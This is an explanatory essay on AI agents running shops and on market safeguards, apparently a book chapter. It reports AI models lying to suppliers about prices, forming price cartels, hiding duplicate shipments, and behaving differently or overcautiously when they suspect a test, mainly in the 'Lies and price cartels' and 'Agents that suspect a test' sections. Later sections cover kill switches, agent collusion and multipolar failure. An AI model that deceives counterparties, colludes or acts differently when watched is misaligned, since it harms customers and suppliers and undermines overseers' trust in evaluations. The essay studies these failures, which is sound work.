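In early 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shop and acted as the wholesaler without telling the model. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices and chat with staff on Slack.

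Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes part of the instructions given to Claudius. Under them, Claudius owned a vending machine, had to generate profits by stocking it with popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. It was also not supposed to order much more than the machine and the stockroom could hold. So Claudius had a clear objective and at least a rough limit on its orders.

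According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop run by the agent Claudius lost money. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke and others wanted one too, Claudius bought a large number, quoted prices without doing any research, and sold them for less than they had cost. When somebody offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also charged $3 for a Coke Zero beside a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free, and didn't change this when a customer pointed it out.

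Customers also talked Claudius into discounts, and it gave some goods away. Employees got 25 percent off, although they made up nearly all of its customers. The discount would have cut the price of a drink that cost the shop $3 from $3.75 to $2.81. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

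Some of its mistakes were unrelated to generosity. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. At the end of March it reported discussing restocking with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs. The next day it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this.

### What changed in the second phase

The second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a much better business. Newer models ran the shop, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. They had a customer database, a proper web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

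According to Anthropic, one of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery dates for new products with its research tools before quoting them. Its prices went up and its promised delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic.

A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as Claudius, so it isn't surprising that it had the same weakness. The two agents also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

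Determined customers could still exploit the shop. An employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that colleagues had voted for a particular name for the chief executive, and Claudius then announced that a human employee had won the job. Wall Street Journal reporters did more damage when Anthropic gave them a machine to test. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), they talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt. The article is about a full-size San Francisco store run by Andon Labs' agents. When a local journalist visited in September 2026, the store had no customers and was losing money fast.

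In Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models invent businesses and run them with real money. In early results, one business, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two sales and lost $503, and another, Santa Picked Up, made four and lost $177. Many human start-ups also lose money at first, so these losses are weak evidence about the models' long-run ability.

### A simulated year of selling snacks

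Experiments in a real shop are slow and hard to repeat, so Andon Labs also built a simulated shop. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but that every model had runs that collapsed. In those runs, the agent would misread a delivery schedule, forget an order, or get stuck on a side issue in what the paper calls a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. The collapses were not clearly linked to when the model's limited memory for text filled up.

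The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives an agent $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. The agent pays $2 a day for the machine, and the run ends early if it can't pay for more than ten days in a row. It finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email and sets its own prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

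Scores have risen quickly. The table gives average balances at the end of the year, from results published in September and November 2026.

| Model | Developer | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 |
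| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make more than $60,000, so even the best models miss most of the available profit. But the top models no longer lose track of the task. They keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, and they find good prices by bargaining hard or looking for other suppliers.

### Lies and price cartels

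The instructions for Vending-Bench 2 tell the agent that it will be judged "solely" on its bank account balance. Several models have lied to raise that balance. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was visible to the model at the time, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5.5 lying to suppliers about what it had paid others. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged those amounts. It claimed, for example, that a can of Coke that had cost it about $1.20 had cost 95 cents. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a can of soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1. The competitor matched the false price,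 saving it 35 cents a can.

GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods that they had forgotten to charge for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its own notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments, and it refused most refunds. GPT-6 Astra never lied and made more money than any of them. Lying can help in a single negotiation, but a model doesn't have to lie to do well over the year.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a second version of the test, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. Claude Fable 5 had done so in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for the earlier Opus 4.8, according to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*. These agents made written price agreements, which competition law prohibits, whereas the Q-learning programs only reacted to each other's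 prices.

The cartels weren't always stable. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to two rivals and soon sold below it.

Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times in its arena games and rejected it each time. The benchmark still scored it on money, so the change from Opus 5 probably came from Anthropic's training. The newer model does not seem more honest in general, since it still lied to suppliers.

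### Agents that suspect a test

A simulation is weaker evidence about real shops if the agent recognizes it as one, because the agent may then treat customers worse than it would treat real people. Slides from an Andon Labs talk, which AI Engineer (2026) published, quote Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

An agent that suspects it is being tested can also become too cautious. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), says that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the benchmark from a paper about it. The model suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and it thought customers' complaints were test questions. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly, and paid about 40 percent more than necessary. Andon Labs thinks the model's caution explains only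 part of its low score.

So models may lie or fix prices more or less often in a real business than in these tests. But the tests do show that when the only stated goal is to make money, some current models will do both without being told to.

### Which failures came from the objective

Few of these failures resulted from the owners' instructions. Claudius failed at its objective, which was to make a profit, so its losses aren't an example of objective misspecification. The table sorts the main failures by their most likely cause.

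| Failure | Likeliest cause | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Beer orders that differ between identical games | Interaction of agents that each neglect beer on order | A budget limit, training in every seat |
| Tungsten cubes sold below cost | Missing feedback about costs | Displaying the purchase price, required research |
| Discounts, refunds and giveaways | Eagerness to please, learned in training | Stricter instructions |
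| Invented accounts, forgotten orders | Losing track of the state of the business | Better records, newer models |
| Lies to suppliers and price cartels | An objective that counts only money, with no rule against either | Different training, for cartels |

Claudius's eagerness to please doesn't fit neatly into the five causes. Anthropic had trained the model to be a helpful assistant before it ran the shop, and suspects that this made it too willing to agree to customers' requests. Unlike a fixed rule, a language model has habits from training that may conflict with the objective its owner writes. If an objective was wrong here, it was the one used in training, which suited a chatbot better than an agent running a shop.

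It is hard to say how much of the loss this explains. Anthropic reports that the same eagerness persisted in the second phase, yet most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, so better information about costs may have mattered more. But the shop also got newer models and stricter instructions, and its customers grew tired of asking for discounts, all of which could also have reduced the losses.

When an agent loses track of the business, the failure is closest to a missing or misleading feedback signal. An agent that forgets an order is like a beer-game player who ignores stock already on the way. Inventing a bank account is stranger, because the agent acts on false input that it produced itself.

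The lies and cartels are the best evidence of a wrong objective. Any real owner of a vending business would care about lawsuits and losing suppliers' trust, which the instructions leave out. The agents also search for ways to make money, which the textbook's pricing rules couldn't do. But the objective doesn't fully explain the behavior, because different models behaved very differently when told to pursue it. The instructions could also include a constraint that bans lying and price-fixing. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to a similar instruction, but other models might not.

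### Noticing an absurd price

Bordeebook's program could list a book about flies for $23.7 million because its pricing formula contained no information about what a book is. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about books and prices, and would very probably recognize that figure as absurd if asked. It is less clear whether it would notice the error while working on something else.

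Project Vend suggests that early agents often didn't look for facts relevant to their decisions, though they could use those facts once a person raised them. In the second phase, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius, the agent running the shop, and a second agent acting as chief executive were both ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a US law of 1958 bans trading in onion futures. The chief executive agent immediately canceled the plan. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and backed down when a colleague objected. Such corrections didn't always last. Claudius could follow an argument about its discounts and agree with it, but it soon returned to its earlier behavior.

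Vending-Bench 2 tests more systematically how agents respond to bad prices, since some of its suppliers quote unreasonable ones on purpose. The best models of 2026 usually look for another supplier, which is an advance on a program that marks up any price it receives. Fable 5.2's overpayments show that a capable model can still miss a bad price, or at least accept one.

Owners can make such checks more dependable by requiring them, as Anthropic did with new products. They can also leave the arithmetic to ordinary software. Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 broke the beer game's basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases, which a simple ordering formula would never do.

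## Trading halts and hard limits: what adding the missing constraint has done

A budget limit improved language models' play in a simulation, the beer game. Since 2013, American stock exchanges have had hard limits on real trading in almost every listed stock. They adopted these limits because of the crash of May 6, 2010, when some investors sold shares for a penny each. If a missing constraint made those trades possible, adding it should have made them rare.

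### Price bands for single stocks

The limits on single stocks go by the name limit up-limit down. A committee of the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, runs the system. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A central computer averages the prices at which a stock has traded over the past five minutes. This average is the reference price, and the computer replaces it only when the new figure differs by at least 1 percent.
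2. The computer sets a band around the reference price. It is 5 percent either way for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10 percent for most other stocks.
3. No exchange may trade the stock outside the band.
4. If the lowest offer to sell drops to the bottom of the band, or the highest offer to buy rises to the top, a 15-second countdown starts.
5. If someone accepts the offer or its owner cancels it in that time, trading carries on. Otherwise trading in the stock stops for five minutes.

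A stock with a reference price of $25 and a 5 percent band can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. The bands are wider for stocks that cost $3 or less, and for large companies they double in the last 25 minutes of the day. Procter & Gamble's shares plunged from $60 in 2010. A 5 percent band would at first have blocked any trade below $57, and trading would have paused if buyers hadn't turned up within 15 seconds.

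In 2025 the countdown started 97,195 times and led to 10,763 pauses, about 43 per trading day. Roughly 89 percent of the countdowns ended without a pause. Countdowns were 29 percent more common than in 2024, and pauses were 22 percent more common. Smaller companies accounted for most of the pauses. The roughly 1,000 largest companies together had about one pause every two or three days. Pauses were about five times as common per minute in the first 15 minutes of trading as in the middle of the day, because fewer firms have settled on a price that early.

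Sudden gaps in liquidity still happen every day, but price bands reduce the losses they cause. An investor whose order arrives during a gap waits a few minutes instead of selling for a penny. Some of the improvement also comes from regulators' ban on stub quotes after the 2010 crash, because most of the penny trades had been matched against those quotes.

On the morning of June 3, 2024, a software fault disrupted the price bands for about an hour, and Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares, normally worth more than $600,000 each, traded at $185.10. The New York Stock Exchange canceled the trades. One morning is a small sample, but it suggests that the bands were still preventing such prices 14 years after the crash.

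The bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. The committee sees no need to change the percentages, but it is working on bands for overnight trading.

### Halts for the whole market

The exchanges also stop all trading in US shares when the S&P 500 falls too far below the previous day's close. A fall of 7 or 13 percent before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day.

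US exchanges first adopted market-wide halts in 1988, after the 1987 crash, but the threshold in force on May 6, 2010 was too high to trigger one. It required a 10 percent fall in the Dow, which was down about 9 percent at its lowest that day. The current rule halts trading when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent. That index was down more than 8 percent, so the current rule would have stopped trading, though probably only shortly before prices began to recover.

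The current rule's first real test came in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The 7 percent trigger stopped trading four times in eight trading days.

| Date | Trading stopped | After trading resumed | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | Rose, then fell again | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | Rose a little, then fell further | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | Opened lower, recovered, fell late in the day | −12% |
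| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | Fell further, then rose | −5.2% |

The SEC asked the exchanges and FINRA to review these halts. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts worked as intended and appeared to calm the market without doing harm. This fairly cautious conclusion comes from the organizations that operate the halts, advised by large trading firms and investors. Nobody can know how the same mornings would have gone without a halt.

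On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had halted trading. This doesn't count against the halts, because keeping prices up would have hidden a real fall in the value of shares after investors learned that much of the economy was about to shut down.

The review did find a weakness in how the market-wide halts worked alongside the overnight limit on futures prices. Before each of the first three halts, the E-mini futures contract had already fallen 5 percent overnight, the most its exchange then allowed. Once the price hit that limit, it could no longer show how far investors expected shares to fall. The exchange has since widened the overnight limit to 7 percent, and after a market-wide halt it reopens futures five minutes before shares, so that buyers and sellers have a current futures price to refer to when share trading resumes.

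The halts also depend on a single number, the value of the S&P 500. On March 16 the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened, before most of its stocks had completed their opening auctions. The MWCB Working Group didn't want to delay the halts, but recommended a second, independent calculation of the index in case the first fails.

### August 24, 2015: when pauses separated prices

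The single-stock bands did worse on the morning of August 24, 2015. Fears about China's economy had driven US futures down before the market opened, and many shares opened late. Pauses then spread through exchange-traded funds. There were 1,278 pauses in 471 funds and stocks that day, about 30 times the daily average in 2025.

Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. That morning some of those shares hadn't started trading and others were paused, so arbitrageurs couldn't tell what a fund was worth or sell the shares to offset their risk. Many stopped buying. Investors' sell orders kept arriving, including stop-loss orders with no lower price limit, so a fund would fall to the bottom of its price band, pause, reopen lower and pause again.

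The errors were so large that two funds tracking the S&P 500 fell by very different amounts, although they held the same shares. SPY fell about 8 percent at its worst, while iShares Core S&P 500 fell about 26 percent. An investor who sold the iShares fund at the bottom lost about a fifth of its value for reasons unrelated to the companies in it.

The bands were meant to prevent this kind of trade, but here they made it more likely. The firms' separate pauses in 2010 had done similar damage. The pauses of 2015 were compulsory, but they still covered one security at a time, and the arbitrageurs needed dozens of securities to be trading at once. Exchanges later changed the auction that reopens a stock after a pause, so that it waits for more orders if the price would otherwise be too far from the last price. In 2025 the roughly 4,000 exchange-traded products in the committee's figures averaged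 about two pauses a day in total.

### China's breaker and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move stopped it for the rest of the day.

On January 4, the first trading day, the index fell 5 percent soon after 1 p.m. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7 percent in about six minutes. On January 7, the first halt came within 15 minutes of the opening, and the loss reached 7 percent about two minutes after the halt ended. The regulator withdrew the breaker that night. It said the rule had done more harm than good, citing the magnet effect as a reason.

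The magnet effect is a rush to sell before a trading halt, which makes the halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) shows that it can occur without panic, among investors who make no mistakes. In the paper's model, the more optimistic investors borrow from the less optimistic ones to buy more stock. For example, an optimist with $100 of their own might borrow $50 to hold $150 of stock. This is reasonable while the market is open, because they can keep selling stock to repay the loan if the price falls.

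A halt takes that option away. The stock could be worth far less by the time the optimist can sell, and the $50 debt could ruin them. So they must repay it before trading stops by selling $50 of stock. The only possible buyers are pessimists, who will buy only at a lower price. All the investors can work this out in advance, so the price starts falling before it reaches the threshold and becomes more volatile as it gets closer. Both effects make the price more likely to reach the threshold than it would be without the rule.

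The effect is strongest when pessimists own only a small share of the market's wealth. They would ordinarily have little influence on the price, but they set the price when the market is near the threshold.

In the model, a halt lasts for the rest of the trading day, as it did under China's 7 percent trigger. That trigger was only two percentage points beyond the first, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell at once. The US triggers leave six points between the first halt and the second, and 13 between the first and the one that ends the day. The MWCB Working Group considered lowering the first US trigger to 5 percent but decided against it because triggers set too low had worked badly in US markets before. In October 1997, for example, a halt after a fall of about 4.5 percent led to a second fall that closed the market early.

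Two days in China can't prove the magnet effect, since frightened investors might have sold just as quickly without a breaker. January 11 is a little more informative, because the breaker was gone and the index fell another 5 percent, but over a full day's trading. So the breaker probably didn't make investors want to sell, but it seems to have squeezed their selling into a few minutes.

March 2020 is a less useful test than it seems of whether traders rush to sell before a halt. The S&P 500 never reached the 13 percent trigger, even on March 16, when it closed down 12 percent. But the late drop that day came in the last 35 minutes of trading, when a 13 percent decline would no longer have stopped trading, so traders had no halt at that level to sell ahead of.

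### Crypto's liquidations of October 10, 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges have no shared price bands or trading halts, and much of the trading on them uses borrowed money. A trader might put up $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position in bitcoin. If bitcoin falls 9 percent, the trader has lost $900, and the exchange's software automatically sells the position before the last $100 is gone. This sale, called liquidation, protects the exchange and the traders on the other side.

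It also creates a feedback loop, because each forced sale lowers the price and brings other traders closer to liquidation. Suppose each 1 percent fall forces exchanges to sell $500 million of positions, and selling this much lowers the price by another 0.8 percent. The loop gain is 0.8, so a 1 percent fall eventually becomes a 5 percent fall. If half the buyers then withdraw, the same sale might lower the price by 1.6 percent. The gain is now 1.6, so each round of selling lowers the price more than the last until few borrowed positions are left or new buyers arrive.

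On Friday, October 10, 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 that day to around $105,000, and many smaller coins lost more than half their value. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidated positions and 1.6 million affected traders within 24 hours. It thought the true total was higher, because Binance, the largest exchange, published only one liquidation per second. The coin ATOM, normally worth a few dollars, briefly traded on Binance at a tenth of a cent, apparently because the only buy orders left were years old and had the same effect as the stub quotes of 2010.

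When a liquidated position can't be sold for enough to cover its losses, an exchange first draws on a reserve fund. If that isn't enough, the exchange closes other traders' profitable positions. A firm that owns a coin and has bet against it elsewhere to offset the risk can have that bet closed. The firm then holds the coin without the offset, which gives it a reason to sell.

Binance's prices added a second loop. Traders there could use USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar, as collateral. USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying close to a dollar on other markets. Binance valued the collateral at its own market price, so a trader with $1,000 of USDe now had only $650 of collateral and might be liquidated even if their bets hadn't changed. Liquidation could then mean selling more USDe on the same market. The price was supposed to measure what the collateral was worth, but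 it mostly reflected how few people were buying USDe on Binance at that moment.

Binance says the wider market hit bottom about 15 minutes before the worst of the token's fall. If so, this loop can't have caused the crash, though it did increase the losses of Binance's customers. The company paid about $283 million in compensation for USDe and two other tokens, and changed how it valued them.

The S&P 500 fell only 2.7 percent that day, but trading halts can't explain why shares fell less than bitcoin, because the index never came near the 7 percent drop that triggers a halt. Shares fell less partly because investors borrow much less to buy them. The stock market did benefit from closing for the weekend. Bitcoin's worst minutes came at about 5:20 p.m. in New York, after regular share trading had ended, and by Monday Trump had softened his tone and the S&P 500 rose 1.6 percent.

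A trading halt on one crypto exchange might have made things worse, because its customers would have been unable to trade while prices moved elsewhere, much like the arbitrageurs of August 2015. Pricing collateral more fairly was a smaller change, and it didn't require agreement among rival exchanges.

### The Bank of England on trading agents

Regulators are now asking whether AI agents that trade would need halts of their own. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed this in a speech on June 30, 2026. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) explains her concern that many agents might respond to the same trigger in the same way and amplify a fall, especially if their objectives had drifted from what their owners or the public wanted.

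She mentioned two remedies that researchers could explore. One is a guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The other is to build public policy goals into the agents' objectives. The Bank is also working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find which design features lead agents to herd.

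The first remedy adds a constraint, which is much easier to write than the second remedy's change to the objective. Rewarding an agent partly for keeping markets stable would require some measure of stability, which would be another proxy, and the agent's owner would be paying for a benefit that went mostly to other people. But if a kill switch stopped only the AI agents while they were supplying much of the liquidity, the effect would resemble that of the firms' pauses in 2010. Breeden's version avoids this because it could stop trading across the whole market.

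Breeden, of the Bank of England, said in a speech that a person can't realistically approve everything an agent does. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, described the speech as a possible change of policy after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were enough. Three months later the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch, according to Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*.

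In May 2024 Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents might worsen volatility or collude in ways that were hard to detect, and that heads of trading would be held responsible. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reported the warning. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026 he was again warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Trading halts might help with volatility but would not prevent collusion.

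Later that month, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both individually and in groups.

For now this is mostly preparation. Breeden said that trading firms mainly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though she thought this could change quickly. Human traders consider agentic traders "a long way off", citing the risk of an agent going rogue and the value of personal relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*). They have an obvious interest in believing this, but their view fits Breeden's account of current use.

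### Falls too slow to stop

All these limits respond to fast moves or to large moves within a single day. The bands on single stocks follow the average price of the past five minutes, so they move down as the price does. If a stock falls steadily by 1 percent a minute, it is only about 2.5 percent below that average, or perhaps 4 percent below the reference price when that price is slightly out of date. A 5 percent band would never stop the fall, even though the stock would lose 26 percent in half an hour. The market-wide halts compare prices with the previous day's close, so they would catch a fall like that across the whole market but miss a fall of 3 percent a day for two weeks.

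A trading halt is reasonable for a stock exchange, which should not decide what a company is worth. The halt gives people time to notice a mistake or bring in buyers, and then trading continues. A broker can set tighter limits on its own orders, as the market access rule requires, because it knows roughly what it meant to trade.

A pause is much less useful when the objective is wrong. Zillow overpaid for houses for months, so its managers had plenty of time to stop. A five-minute pause before each purchase would have changed nothing, because they still wanted to buy more houses. A cap on unsold houses would have helped only if someone had first decided that buying too many was dangerous.

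Limits based on recent prices can even make a bad result harder to reverse. If the sellers in the pricing experiments had faced 5 percent price bands, their algorithms could still have raised prices gradually from the competitive $1.47 to $1.78. But a seller who then tried to return to $1.47 in one step could have gone no lower than $1.69.

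## The argument from these cases to advanced AI agents

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) retells the flash crash of 2010 but calls it a digression. Bostrom writes that the programs involved weren't especially intelligent and that they posed a fundamentally different kind of threat from the one that worries him. He still draws some lessons from the crash. Simple programs can interact in ways that nobody expects. Clever people can base an instruction on an assumption that usually holds, and the program will keep following the instruction when the assumption fails. Some safeguards also have to work automatically, because people are too slow.

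Bostrom has in mind the assumption that heavy trading means plenty of willing buyers. His retelling follows the regulators' account of the crash, but the sell program's reaction to volume probably explains less of the final plunge than the regulators suggested. His point about automatic safeguards has better support, since the price steadied after the exchange paused trading for five seconds.

### Harm from many agents at once

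Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) go further in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They argue that making each agent serve its owner well isn't enough, because capable agents with almost identical objectives could still produce a disaster together. The flash crash is one of their main examples of a destructive feedback loop, and they think its speed set it apart. They expect more such accidents as fast agents spread, because competition pushes firms to use programs that act faster than the people supervising them. They also worry that seemingly different agents may run on the same few models and make the same mistake at the same time.

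The beer game supports the claim about shared objectives, because each team had one and still ran up high costs, although high costs are not a disaster. Hammond and colleagues also discuss chaotic behavior, in which tiny differences grow until nobody can predict the outcome, but in early 2025 they knew of no example among the most advanced AI systems. The language models that later played the beer game came fairly close to being an example, because small random differences between identical games grew into large ones.

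Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) extends the comparison beyond finance. An agent that books the wrong flight is a minor risk, because its owner will trust it less next time. The article presents a cascade among millions of agents, "each doing exactly what it's meant to", as the greater concern. A cascade is more likely the more the agents react to one another. Trading programs all react to the same prices, whereas agents booking flights for different families hardly affect each other until seats run short.

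The AI researcher Andrew Critch takes this argument furthest. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario in which companies adopt software to manage their staff, and those that automate less fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, and they supply people with cheap goods while gradually using up the farmland and drinking water that people need. Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks keeping pace, but the outcome is the same because competition drives every version. Shutting down one company's AI wouldn't help if a competitor took its place.

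The beer game fits this pattern too, since teams of different people produced similar swings in orders. But one careful factory player damped them, so it does matter who fills each role. Critch's story still depends on faulty objectives, spread across many companies. In the story, the companies' true objectives are opaque products of training that nobody fully understands, and a company whose software really served its shareholders would presumably not use up their drinking water.

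### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied a single optimizer whose objective leaves things out. In their model, people value L things and always prefer more of each, but the objective mentions only some of them. The theorem has these conditions:

- All L things draw on limited resources, so beyond some point, more of one means less of another.
- The optimizer pushes its objective as high as it will go, however long that takes.
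- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of value u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded.)
- At least one of the unmentioned things can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, the optimizer eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level, provided that whatever the objective leaves out can fall far enough. When the third condition holds, it is usually because of diminishing returns, meaning that the more you have of something, the less another unit adds relative to the resources it uses.

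Their own example is a system that recommends videos. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each.

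| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective increases with each row of the table, but total value peaks in the middle and ends lower than it began. Designers who checked only the first three rows would conclude that the system was working well.

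No quantity in this example can fall below zero, which limits the damage, as in Neth's two-good example. If Neth's y could fall to −10, the optimizer would gain another 0.07 of x, but the total would drop from 4.25 to about −5.7.

The next table compares the main cases with the theorem's conditions.

| Case | Was anything optimizing? | What the objective left out | Did gaining one cost the other? |
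|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook prices | No | Sales | Yes, until sales reached zero |
| Flash crash sell program | No | The price received | Yes, fast selling lowers the price |
| Knight's router | No | Nothing relevant | Doesn't apply |
| Zillow's purchase target | Yes, the managers | Profit per house | Yes, higher offers won houses and lost money |
| Learned high prices | Yes, rather badly | Customers' welfare, if the owners care about it | Yes, up to the monopoly price |
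| Vending-machine agents | Yes, far from the best possible score | Honesty and legality | Sometimes |

No case meets all the theorem's conditions. Zillow comes closest, because managers pushed the number of purchases up and profit per house down, but they closed the business long before reaching any limit. The vending-machine agents earned about a quarter of what a good strategy would have made, and one that earned nearly the most never lied. An agent that far from the limit can usually raise its score without giving up anything else. So these cases neither confirm nor refute the theorem, which describes the end result of optimization but doesn't predict when the damage will occur.

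The paper's remedies are more directly relevant to the incidents. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the optimizer does no harm if it leaves everything its objective doesn't mention unchanged, though this is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of those things. People can also revise the objective while the system runs, but this works only if the system doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't stop them from making revisions.

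*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) gives similar advice by comparing objectives with business contracts. It argues that writing a perfect objective is routinely impossible, as is writing a perfect contract. People sometimes leave gaps in contracts on purpose because they expect to renegotiate when they know more. Knight's staff had 45 minutes to make a comparable revision to their router, and spent them looking for the fault. Zillow's managers had months, but they couldn't see the losses until the houses sold.

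### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents doesn't mention objectives. After studying the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems have complex interactions, meaning that their parts affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that the output of one part goes straight into the next, with little time for anyone to step in. Perrow added that safety devices can make accidents more likely, because they add complexity and make people overconfident.

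*Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) applies this theory to financial markets, drawing on 189 interviews with people who work in them. The United States has 13 stock exchanges and more than 40 other trading venues, linked by programs that react to each other's orders within millionths of a second.

Min and Borch's best example is a safety check in which trading firms compare the New York Stock Exchange's direct data feed with its public feed to catch errors. On the day of the flash crash, the direct feed ran about 0.008 seconds late on average, but the public feed ran more than 20 seconds late for several stocks. When the feeds disagreed, many programs stopped trading, as their designers intended, and the market lost badly needed buyers. The regulators' staff didn't consider these pauses a dominant cause of the crash, but other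 researchers cited by Min and Borch give them more weight. Each firm acted prudently, and rewriting any one firm's objective would have changed very little.

A rival school studies organizations that run dangerous technology for years without serious accidents, and attributes their safety to their habits. Min and Borch found such habits at Tyler Capital, a trading firm in London. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both of the Atlantic cables that the firm used to monitor its program near Chicago, although the network's operator had deliberately laid them far apart. The program could still trade normally, but the staff couldn't watch it closely enough, so they switched it off within about 30 minutes of learning of the problem. Even a response this careful may be too slow when a program is malfunctioning, since Knight had collapsed in 45 minutes. Min and Borch conclude that markets need both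 careful firms and looser links between them.

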